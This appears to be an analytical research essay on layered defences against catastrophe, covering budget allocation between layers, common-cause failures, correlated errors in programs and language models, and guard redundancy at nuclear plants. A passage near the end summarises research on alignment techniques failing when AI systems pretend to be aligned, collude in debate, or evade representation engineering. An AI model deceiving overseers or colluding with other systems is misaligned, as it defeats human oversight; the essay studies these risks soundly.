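Koehler did not see why a very large probability should be hard to halve. It may be large only because nobody has tried to reduce it, in which case the first serious attempt might halve it. According to *Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord has similarly argued that if extinction risk as a whole is high, people have probably neglected it, so additional work should achieve a lot.

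Cotton-Barratt accepted that his argument rested on assumptions, and said he was not very confident about how closely real cases would follow it. He described the pattern as being about how things tend to work, and "definitely not about pure mathematical facts". A probability as high as 99.999% often means that several separate causes would each be enough to produce the bad outcome, so removing one of them changes little.

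Both of them could be right, about different layers. Suppose a layer fails 99.99% of the time for a single reason, such as a disease with no treatment, and someone develops a drug that saves half of the patients who would otherwise die. The probability of death falls to just under 50%. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a treatment harms nobody and rescues a share m of those who would otherwise suffer the outcome, it multiplies the risk by (1 − m), whatever the initial risk, so under this model a probability near 1 is no harder to halve than a smaller one.

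*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes when we can expect a treatment to cut risk by the same proportion in different groups. Penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain of bacteria. If two groups have the same share of patients with such a strain, and having it is unrelated to their other risks, penicillin cuts the risk of rheumatic fever by the same proportion in both. The paper makes an exception for death from all causes, because no treatment can plausibly guarantee survival. A patient whom penicillin saves from one disease can still die of another.

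### What evidence would settle it

Doctors have the same disagreement about patients at high risk. Many assume that a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, instead derive a model in which the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the patients at highest risk benefit little or not at all. They admit that their result depends on their assumptions, and that choosing between the two views would require data on high-risk patients, whom trials usually exclude.

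The two views predict nearly the same thing for low-risk groups, so data from those groups help little in choosing between them. Colnet and colleagues discuss a treatment for high blood pressure that cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40%, both in people who started with a risk of 1.5% and in people who started at 20%. If it had instead multiplied everyone's odds by 0.6, the reduction in the higher-risk group would have been about 35%. At a starting risk of 99%, multiplying the odds by 0.6 would reduce the risk by less than 1%, compared with 40% under a constant proportional reduction.

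When a layer almost always fails, serious attempts to improve it would give the most direct evidence of how hard that is. For rabies, such attempts have mostly failed. *Lyssaviruses and rabies*, a 2017 review, puts the death rate at over 99.9% once a patient has symptoms. In 2004 doctors put an infected teenager into a coma and gave her antiviral drugs, and she survived. Others have since tried coma treatment, and *Human Rabies Treatment*, a later review, reports at least 53 documented failures. *Comparing clinical protocols for the treatment of human rabies* concludes that the best option is still to give vaccine and antibodies soon after contact with the animal. Work should therefore focus on the stage before symptoms, and neglect alone does not explain why the later stage is so deadly.

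Type 1 diabetes killed nearly everyone who had it until doctors began treating it with insulin in 1922. Patients lacked one hormone, and supplying it was enough to keep most of them alive for years.

People can study why a layer would fail, even though nobody can run trials on human extinction. For example, a shelter might almost certainly fail to keep its occupants alive for ten years. If its only fault is a lack of stored food, buying food might halve the probability of failure many times over. If the air filters, water supply and generators would each fail as well, the food alone would save almost nobody. Engineers could find out which is the case by running the shelter for a year or two while topping up its supplies from outside, and counting how many other things went wrong.

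Cotton-Barratt thinks investing in an untested layer can still be a good bet, as long as there is a good chance that its pass probability is well below 1. He would dismiss an untested layer only if there were a fairly strong argument that a threat would be very hard to stop at that stage.

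## How to divide a budget between layers

The layer with the lowest cost per halving may lose that advantage as spending on it rises, so a planner has to know when to move to another layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend that anyone with a large enough budget put a substantial amount into each of the three layers, because returns diminish. Whether diminishing returns support this recommendation depends on what is diminishing.

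### The condition for the best split

Let s1, s2 and s3 be the amounts spent on prevention, response and resilience, which together must equal the budget. Let f1(s1) be the share of prevention's pass probability that remains after spending s1, so that f1(0) = 1, and define f2 and f3 in the same way for the other layers. With c, g and e as the probabilities before anyone spends this money, the total risk afterwards is

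p = (c × g × e) × f1(s1) × f2(s2) × f3(s3)

The planner wants the split that makes p as small as possible. The starting probabilities enter p only as a constant factor, so they affect the size of the risk but not which split is best. Two planners who disagree about whether e is 0.01 or 0.2 should divide the money the same way if they agree on the proportional reductions it would buy.

Call the proportional reduction from one more dollar the layer's *responsiveness*, k. In calculus terms it is

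k = −f′(s) / f(s)

Moving one dollar from prevention to response raises the total risk by the fraction k1, because prevention is weaker, and lowers it by the fraction k2, because response is stronger. The move therefore helps whenever k2 is larger than k1. At the best split, no such move between layers helps, so the last dollar spent on each funded layer reduces the risk by the same proportion. The first dollar spent on an unfunded layer would reduce it by no more than that.

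The best division depends on how much each layer would improve with extra money, given what is already spent on it. In the podcast by Koehler and colleagues, Cotton-Barratt imagined that people had worked hard to keep dangerous biological agents away from terrorists but had done no technical work on slowing an engineered pandemic. He took that as a clue that the neglected stage might still offer cheap improvements.

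The starting probabilities cancel only if they do not affect responsiveness. They sometimes do, for example if a layer that almost always fails is harder to improve.

### Two ways to spend $20 million

Suppose a planner has $20 million for prevention and response, and resilience stays as it is. All the figures here are invented.

In a *constant-cost* example, spending lowers prevention's pass probability at a steady rate of 7% per million dollars, and response's at 5%. Spending s million dollars therefore multiplies the pass probability by exp(−0.07 × s) at prevention or exp(−0.05 × s) at response. Spending a $20 million budget entirely on prevention leaves exp(−1.4), or 0.247, of the original risk, while an even split leaves exp(−0.7 − 0.5), or 0.301. Halving the risk always costs $9.9 million at prevention and $13.9 million at response, so the next million achieves more at prevention however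 much has already been spent there.

In a *rising-cost* example, the remaining shares are 1/(1 + s/5) for prevention and 1/(1 + s/10) for response. The first halving of prevention's pass probability costs $5 million, the next costs $10 million and the one after that $20 million. Responsiveness is 1/(5 + s1) at prevention and 1/(10 + s2) at response. These are equal when s1 is $5 million more than s2, so the best split is $12.5 million for prevention and $7.5 million for response. It leaves

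1/3.5 × 1/1.75 = 0.163

of the original risk, compared with 0.20 if everything goes to prevention.

| Prevention / response ($ million) | Risk left, constant cost | Risk left, rising cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 0.247 | 0.200 |
| 12.5 / 7.5 | 0.287 | 0.163 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.301 | 0.167 |
| 0 / 20 | 0.368 | 0.333 |

The even split is nearly optimal in the rising-cost example, so a planner who knows that costs rise in this way needs only a rough idea of how fast they rise.

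### Diminishing in what?

The argument for spreading the money rests on what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call "the familiar phenomenon of diminishing marginal returns". They say it may be best to begin with one layer, but once people have made the easiest improvements there, another layer becomes equally cost-effective.

But returns also diminish in the constant-cost example if they are measured in percentage points. The first $10 million spent on prevention removes about 50% of its original pass probability, and the next $10 million removes only about 25%. Splitting the money is still a mistake, because both sums achieve the same proportional reduction. Spreading the money makes sense only if each successive *halving* costs more than the last.

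There is an exact test. Write S for a layer's pass probability as a function of spending, S′ for its slope and S″ for the rate at which the slope changes. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses the quantity

γ = (S″ × S) / (S′)² − 1

Returns diminish in percentage points if γ is above −1, but in halvings only if γ is above 0. (Mathematicians call a curve *log-convex* if γ is never negative.) A straight-line decline has a γ of −1, the constant-cost example 0 and the rising-cost example 1. Between −1 and 0, each million removes fewer percentage points than the one before but a larger share of what remains. The planner should therefore concentrate the budget in that range, even though returns diminish in the usual sense.

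The low-hanging fruit argument works well for a layer made of barriers that a threat must pass one after another. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) models a computer user choosing among protections, each with a price and a factor by which it multiplies the probability of a loss. The user wants the set of protections within budget whose factors have the smallest product. If the user could buy any fraction of a protection, they would rank protections by how many times each halves the probability per dollar, and buy from the top. Each halving would then cost at least as much as the one before, and more whenever the user moved on to a less cost-effective protection.

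The argument can fail if a layer has several separate faults, any of which lets the threat through. Suppose a layer fails 45% of the time. Four faults account for 10 percentage points each, and the last 5 points come from causes that nobody can fix. Each fault costs $5 million to repair. The first repair cuts the failure rate from 45% to 35%, a proportional reduction of 22%, and the fourth cuts it from 15% to 5%, a reduction of 67%. With two such layers and $20 million, repairing all four faults in one layer leaves a combined failure probability of 0.05 × 0.45, or 0.0225. Repairing two faults in each leaves 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, which is nearly three times as much. A planner with $40 million would repair both layers, but should still finish one before starting the other, in case funding stops.

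A model of stadium security shows the same thing more clearly. In *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection*, Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues (2022) consider an outer ring of sensors and an inner ring that looks for whatever the outer one missed. In their simplest case, each ring's detection rate is proportional to its budget. The rings have separate budgets, so the best plan is to spend both in full. But suppose instead that the rings shared one budget, just large enough to make a single ring perfect. Dividing it equally would give each ring a 50% detection rate and let a quarter of the contraband through, more than any other split, while spending it all on either ring would let nothing through. Real sensors are not perfect, and the advantage of concentrating the budget shrinks as the best achievable detection rate falls.

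Even with separate budgets, Asamov and colleagues found the general problem difficult, because each budget has to cover many sensors on different paths. They assume diminishing returns in detection, but the function they want to maximise still curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. None of the standard optimisation methods they tried worked in every case. Checking every combination was impractical, since four inner sensors and eight outer ones, with 100 possible settings each, would give 10^24 combinations. Instead, they calculated the best result for each pair of sensors at every level of spending, then combined those results step by step.

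Missile defence may come closer to the constant-cost example. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting a missile, independently of the others, every additional interceptor halves the chance that the missile gets through. Military researchers began studying how to divide resources between layers decades ago. Los Alamos National Lab's *Optimal deployment of missile interceptors* is about the most effective split between midcourse defences, which intercept warheads in space, and terminal defences, which intercept them near their targets. In *A New Methodology for Assessing Multilayer Missile Defense Options*, Larson and Kent (1995) also consider the number of layers, the number of attacking objects and the requirement that none get through.

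The claim that diminishing returns favour spending on all the layers is right for layers where each further halving of the risk costs more than the last, but it does not follow from diminishing returns in the ordinary sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not assume a particular curve for returns, and they suggested that later researchers try some.

### Small budgets and start-up costs

They add that defending in depth tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". This is correct in the rising-cost example, where prevention starts with a responsiveness of 20% per million dollars and response starts with 10%. Prevention's responsiveness does not fall to 10% until it has received $5 million, so a planner with less than that should spend everything on prevention. In the constant-cost example, no budget is large enough to justify a second layer.

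Whether a layer already receives "relatively much" depends on what everyone spends on it, including other funders. If governments have already put $12.5 million into prevention and nothing into response, prevention's responsiveness has fallen to under 6% per million. A donor with $100,000 should then give all of it to response, even though response is harder to improve from scratch. This makes the overall split between the layers more even.

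Start-up costs make concentration attractive for larger budgets too. Suppose that in the rising-cost example, response needs $4 million for premises and training before any further spending has an effect, which leaves $16 million of the $20 million to divide. The best split between the two layers is then $10.5 million for prevention and $5.5 million for response, which leaves 0.208 of the risk. Prevention alone would leave 0.200, so response is no longer worth starting. With a budget of $40 million, response is worth starting, because the best split leaves 0.077 and prevention alone leaves 0.111. The condition about the last dollar holds at both of these splits, so the planner has to compare the total risk left with and without response to decide whether to fund it.

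Projects that come only in whole units cause a similar problem. Suppose the budget is $10 million. One project costs $6 million and cuts the total risk by 60%, and two others cost $5 million each and each cut it by 50%. The $6 million project buys the most halvings per dollar, but choosing it leaves too little money for either of the others, and 40% of the risk remains. The two cheaper projects together leave 25%. Lelarge points out that choosing among indivisible protections is the *knapsack problem*, a standard puzzle about fitting the most valuable set of items into a limited space.

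A planner may also be able to choose how many layers to build. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a paper on computer security, describes a trade-off between the number of defences and the hardness of each, since harder defences cost more. Suppose a defence that fails with probability q costs $1 million divided by q. With $20 million, one can buy a single defence that fails 5% of the time, or two that each fail 10% of the time, for a combined probability of 1%. The best choice is seven defences that each fail 35% of the time, which together fail about 0.06% of the time. Beyond seven, the combined probability rises again, and twenty defences at $1 million each would all be certain to fail. This calculation assumes that the defences do not share a weakness, which becomes less plausible as their number grows.

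### What economists assume about protection

Economists modelled spending on protection long before anyone applied the idea to extinction. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) ask how much a firm should spend to protect one set of data. Without new spending, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z lowers this to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to minimise the sum of its expected losses and its spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra unit of spending lowers the probability, but by less than the one before. They study two families of curves for S. The parameter α sets how productive the spending is, and β sets how steeply the probability falls.

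| Curve | Probability after spending z | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | v / (αz + 1)^β | αβ / (αz + 1) |
| Class II | v^(αz + 1) | α × ln(1/v) |
| Footnote | v × exp(−αz(1 − v)) | α × (1 − v) |

The rising-cost example is Class I with β = 1. Its responsiveness falls with spending, which is a reason to spread the money, and does not depend on the starting probability v, which is a reason to ignore v when dividing the budget. Neither reason applies to the other two curves, although they satisfy the same assumptions. For any given v they decline exponentially, as in the constant-cost example, so their responsiveness does not fall with spending, but it does depend on v.

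In Class II, spending 1/α on a layer squares its pass probability, as if the money bought a second, independent copy of the layer. In the running example, the pass probabilities are 0.20 for prevention, 0.50 for response and 0.01 for resilience. If squaring any of them costs $10 million, that sum halves the pass probability once at response, 2.3 times at prevention and 6.6 times at resilience, so all the money should go to resilience, the strongest layer.

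Gordon and Loeb use the same curve but conclude that a firm may do best to protect data of middling vulnerability. In one of their examples, spending is worthwhile only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. They consider separate sets of data, each of which can suffer its own loss, so the benefit of spending depends on the absolute reduction in v. If the three numbers were separate dangers with equal losses, $10 million would remove 25 percentage points from the danger of 0.50, 16 from the danger of 0.20 and about one from the danger of 0.01. Their advice therefore applies to a list of separate dangers, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the layers of a chain.

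Class II may also be unreliable for comparing layers of different strengths, since a second copy of a layer that stops 99% of threats would presumably cost more than a second copy of one that stops half. Gordon and Loeb chose these curves partly for their simplicity and did not derive any of them from data. They used Class II to prove that it is not always best to spend the most on protecting the most vulnerable data.

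A 1972 model by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separates two kinds of protective spending. *Self-protection* lowers the probability of a loss, as a burglar alarm does. *Self-insurance* makes the loss smaller if it happens. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) treats both as alternatives to market insurance. If extinction is the only outcome that matters, all three layers count as self-protection. For a planner who cares about expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, self-insurance lowers another factor in the product. Halving the loss is then worth as much as halving its probability, and the last dollar spent on each should buy the same proportional reduction.

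Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of work since then, writes the standard version for someone with wealth w who spends x and might lose an amount D. The person maximises

P(x) × u(w − x − D) + (1 − P(x)) × u(w − x)

where P(x) is the probability of the loss and u measures how much the person values a given level of wealth. If x is already fixed and the only question is how to divide it between layers, neither value of u changes, so the person should simply minimise P. Attitudes to risk make no difference to the split.

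They do affect the size of the budget, but a more cautious person will not necessarily spend more, because money spent on protection is gone even if the loss happens anyway, which makes the worst outcome worse. Peter also notes that diminishing returns and risk aversion together do not guarantee that this function has a single peak. As with start-up costs, a level of spending where the last dollar just pays for itself may not be the best one.

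### How much to spend in total

Improving one layer leaves less risk for the others to remove, so improving them has a smaller absolute benefit. This doesn't change how best to divide a fixed budget, because the benefit of further work shrinks by the same proportion at every layer, but it does affect when to stop spending.

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, so the expected loss is $100 million. Two projects, at different layers, cost $30 million each, and each would halve the risk. The first one funded removes $50 million of expected loss, so it is worth buying. The second removes only $25 million, less than it costs. If two agencies each judged their own project against today's risk, both would go ahead. They would spend $60 million to remove $75 million of expected loss, a net gain of $15 million, when one project alone would have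 gained $20 million.

Economists call such projects *substitutes*. Peter observes that two kinds of self-protection can be either substitutes or complements, which make each other more valuable, and that few models in this literature include several kinds of effort. Layers whose pass probabilities multiply are always substitutes in absolute terms, as long as the fixed-factor assumption holds.

A planner who cares only about expected loss should keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of it. If L is the size of the loss, the condition is

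k × p × L = 1

The starting probabilities matter again here because they help determine p. At prevention's steady rate of 7% per million dollars, the planner should stop spending once the remaining expected loss falls to about $14.3 million, whatever it was at the start. If it started at $100 million, the planner should spend about $28 million.

For this curve, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the initial expected loss. Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the pass probability of resilience. Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for Classes I and II, and Lelarge and Baryshnikov independently extended it to all log-convex curves. The limit therefore covers a whole chain if every layer's curve is log-convex and the planner always divides the money optimally. Start-up costs can push the best total above 37%.

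Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their model. They consider it unrealistic to assume that anyone facing an immense loss would care only about its expected size. The 37% limit is therefore no guide to how much the world should spend on preventing extinction. The condition for dividing a fixed budget avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the loss.

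## Whether one layer can be improved while the others stay the same

The rules so far for comparing layers and dividing a budget assume that improving one layer leaves the others unchanged (the fixed-factor assumption). The formula p = c × g × e holds at any given moment without this assumption. But estimating a project's effect requires comparing the world with the project to the world without it, and g and e may differ between the two.

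The assumption that improving one layer leaves the others unchanged is easy to confuse with statistical independence, but either can hold without the other. Suppose two inspectors check the same welds, each misses 10% of cracks, and their mistakes are independent. A crack then gets past both 1% of the time. The first inspector buys a better scanner and now misses only 5%. The second hears about the scanner, starts to hurry, and misses 20%. Their mistakes may still be independent, but a crack gets past both 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the time, so the scanner has not reduced the overall miss rate.

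Now suppose that the pathogens that escape from laboratories tend to be the ones that are hardest to detect afterwards, so prevention and response are not independent. A new rule halves the number of risky experiments of every kind. Half as many pathogens escape, but they are the same mix as before, so g and e do not change and the total risk halves. (A rule that stopped mainly the easily detected ones would change the mix, which is a separate complication.)

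### How much interference cancels an improvement

Suppose a project cuts one pass probability by the fraction r and, as a side effect, multiplies the product of the others by h. The new total risk is

new p = (1 − r) × h × p

A project that cuts one factor by a fraction r leaves the total risk unchanged if another factor is multiplied by h = 1/(1 − r). Halving one factor therefore doesn't reduce the total risk if another doubles, and a rise of about 11% in another factor cancels a 10% cut.

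In the running example, an increase in e from 0.01 to 0.02 would cancel a halving of c, and nobody can measure e well enough to reliably detect a change of one percentage point. To cancel the same halving, g would have to rise from 0.50 to 1, which means response would fail every time. Side effects on the strongest layer therefore deserve the most attention, because a small pass probability can double many times and the first doubling may be hard to notice.

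Making it more blameworthy to create or hide catastrophic risks should strengthen prevention, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that fear of blame also leads people to conceal problems, which can weaken both prevention and response. If new penalties cut c by 30% but concealment raised g from 0.50 to about 0.71, the total risk would stay about the same.

### Failures with a common cause

A single event or weakness can also make several layers fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of course slides on reliability, give the example of two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous rise in pressure. Solids may have plugged the tap they share, or someone may have calibrated both wrongly. The slides distinguish the *root cause*, such as a calibration error, from the *coupling factor* that exposes several components to it, such as shared maintenance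 staff, design or location.

The most common way to calculate the effect is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The number β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component in the group. For two layers that each fail with a small probability x,

P(both fail) ≈ [(1 − β) × x]² + β × x

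If each layer fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, this gives

0.009² + 0.001 = 0.00108

If the layers were independent, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so a fairly small overlap makes the joint risk about eleven times as large. The chain rule gives the same result, because once the first layer has failed, the second fails with probability 0.108 instead of 0.01.

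The common cause also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Change | Probability that all layers fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00108 | |
| Halve one layer's separate failures | 0.00104 | 4% |
| Halve both layers' separate failures | 0.00102 | 6% |
| Add a third layer with the same weakness | 0.00100 | 7% |
| Halve the common cause | 0.00058 | 46% |

The common cause is in effect a separate, one-step route to disaster. It accounts for more than 90% of the total risk, which is the sum of the risk from this route and the risk from the layers failing separately. So the best thing to fix is the plugged tap or the careless calibration, even though each sensor fails on its own nine times as often.

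A less reliable layer can also be the better choice if it fails for different reasons. If the first layer fails 1% of the time, adding a second that fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons brings the chance that both fail to 0.05%. That is less than half the chance with a second layer that fails only 1% of the time, but a tenth of whose failures have causes that also make the first layer fail.

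β is hard to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist from 1987 that scores a system on factors such as physical separation, training and operating procedures. The worst score gives a β of 0.30 and the best about 0.001, and all the scores come from expert judgement. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, uses 37 questions and gives values between 0.01 and 0.10 for sensors and valves. Critics find some of its questions ambiguous and its scores somewhat arbitrary. The model also makes the crude assumption that a common cause always disables everything.

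There is no checklist of coupling factors for layers against extinction, but examples are easy to think of. A collapsed government cannot inspect laboratories, run a quarantine or keep shelters stocked. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat control of AI systems and recovery after a catastrophe as separate quantities, but point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. They add that blocking one step on a pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but that making claims about overall risk also requires examining other pathways and shared vulnerabilities.

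### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Hardware that wears out can plausibly fail at independent times. Design mistakes are less obviously independent, and the best-known test of this comes from software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program without contact with each other, and the system uses the answer most versions give. If the versions fail independently, a few mediocre programs can form a very reliable system.

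In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted.

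Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. According to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, independent failures would have produced only about 127 cases in which at least two programs failed.

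The common faults involved programs from both universities, which suggests that they didn't arise simply because students at the same university had learned the same bad habits. Many were subtle errors of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

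The published counts can also be used to calculate how much a second program helped. The average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and the average pair failed together in about 13. That second figure would have been about 0.4 if failures were independent. A backup therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 50, rather than the nearly 2,000 expected under independence. This is still a large benefit, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They also said that their result might not extend to other programs. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

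Eckhardt and Lee had a theoretical explanation for how people who never communicate can make the same mistakes. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ², and the average of this over all inputs is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

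Independence would give only the first term. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so joint failures are then more common than independence predicts. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard enough that half of all programs get them wrong, and no program fails on the rest. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.25% of them, which is a hundred times the 0.0025% that independence would give. (Layers of protection have the same problem if some threats are harder to stop than others.)

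Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to teams that use different methods. Their model replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. If each method does well where the other does badly, the covariance is negative, and joint failures are rarer than if the methods failed independently. Keeping the teams apart is not enough to achieve this, because they must also find different inputs difficult.

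Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. If two programs fail together once in a billion cases, a million tests would almost certainly not produce a joint failure.

### Shared errors among AI systems

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million cases. At least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many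 programs had the same fault, again a geometrical one. To find the smallest circle containing three points, they computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger than necessary. The fault appeared across companies and programming languages.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain comes from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, because the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the average for single programs is about 173. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but it does little about a mistake that most of the group makes.

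In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often 71 language models made the same mistakes on a multiple-choice test of ordinary questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their designs differed.

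When one model checks another's work, their errors may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. But their main measure starts from cases in which both models are wrong, so it does not give the probability that a checker fails when the first model does. Calculating the risk for a chain of safeguards would require that probability.

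*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors move together perfectly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o is also an old model, but if Kim and colleagues are right about accuracy, the errors of better models may be even more correlated.

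The same question arises for methods of making AI systems safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures are independent, and a one in ten chance if their failures coincide perfectly. To get some idea of how correlated the failures are, they asked which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques fail.

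They found a lot of overlap among the techniques that are easiest to use today. Three of these are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to

- extreme or sudden jumps in capability
- systems that learn early in development to pretend to be aligned
- harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training to many other areas
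- tasks that are about as hard to evaluate as to perform
- training that produces good behaviour only in situations like those seen in training.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but would fail if the two colluded. *Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity directly. It does not rely on systems not to collude, but a deceptive system might get around it. In Dung and Mai's table, the only failure condition that both techniques definitely share is bad generalisation from training. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining the two, and also on other techniques that fail under different conditions from the leading methods, even if these techniques are less reliable individually.

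The beta-factor example supports that recommendation, but the table is weak evidence about how large the overlap is. It records only whether a condition could make a technique fail, not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it. Failures of two techniques that share one weakness could be more strongly correlated than failures of two that share five, if that one weakness is the most likely to matter. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table doesn't list deception or collusion as possible causes of failure for *iterated amplification*, in which a human breaks hard tasks into pieces for AI systems to solve, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain.

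### Whether more guards make a nuclear plant safer

Adding a safeguard can also weaken the ones that are already there. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Sagan described three ways in which it might happen:

- *Common-mode error.* An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and bring the whole aircraft down. Similarly, each new guard might be someone who is working with the attackers.
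- *Social shirking.* People make less effort when they believe that others will do the job.
- *Overcompensation.* People who feel better protected take bigger risks.

A disloyal guard opens a new route to disaster, while shirking breaks the fixed-factor assumption directly, because hiring one guard raises the probability that the others fail. How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody had measured. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, shows how sensitive the conclusion is. In Sagan's example, a lone guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each one. Bunn tried making each guard's effectiveness fall by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. The table gives the resulting probability that an attack gets past all the guards:

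| Guards | No shirking | Each loses 5% | Each loses 15% | Each loses 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 13% | 16% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 44% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 9% | 100% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard makes security slightly worse, and six guards are useless. If each guard instead loses 15% of their effectiveness with each guard added, five is the best number and a sixth does a little harm. With a 5% loss, more guards keep helping, though much less than they would without any shirking. Bunn considers a percentage loss more plausible than a loss in percentage points because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think that guards become useless after the first few.

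Guards can also make each other more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expects a larger force to be more willing to fight. With more guards, a plant can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. A traitor is also a much bigger problem among five guards than among twenty.

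Bunn agreed with Sagan that guards are not like spare machine parts, and added further reasons for worry. Existing guards may have to work longer hours, and a site that hires in a hurry may cut training and background checks. In Bunn's view, these arguments are reasons to think carefully about the size of a guard force, but they do not show that more guards would fail to help. Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, in which both sides carry equipment like laser tag gear.

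Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explored Sagan's ideas with a computer simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. As the number of guards grows, so does the number of infiltrators. Each recruit also becomes more likely to be an infiltrator, because the organisation's ability to supervise its staff does not keep up. Security rises at first, then starts to fall before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring still more guards, which lowers security further, until they reach their budget limit.

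The simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode error made the system backfire, and shirking wasted resources and made the common-mode error worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself but left the system more vulnerable to one. However, Ghaffarzadegan built these mechanisms into the model and, in an early version, held supervision capacity constant. The results show that Sagan's account is coherent, but they are not evidence that real guard forces behave this way. They do suggest expanding supervision along with the guard force.

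### Attackers who change their plans

An intelligent attacker can respond to better protection by going around it, so the usual arithmetic can fail. Vicki Bier, Kjell Hausken and other researchers have used game theory to study how to defend against such attackers.

Suppose smugglers want to bring a weapon into a country and know that they would succeed 10% of the time by road and 8% of the time by sea, so they choose the road. The government then doubles its spending on road checks, which cuts the success rate there to 5%. The smugglers switch to the sea route, so the risk falls only to 8%, rather than to the 5% it would reach if they could not switch. Further spending on road checks will not reduce the risk until the sea route is at least as well protected.

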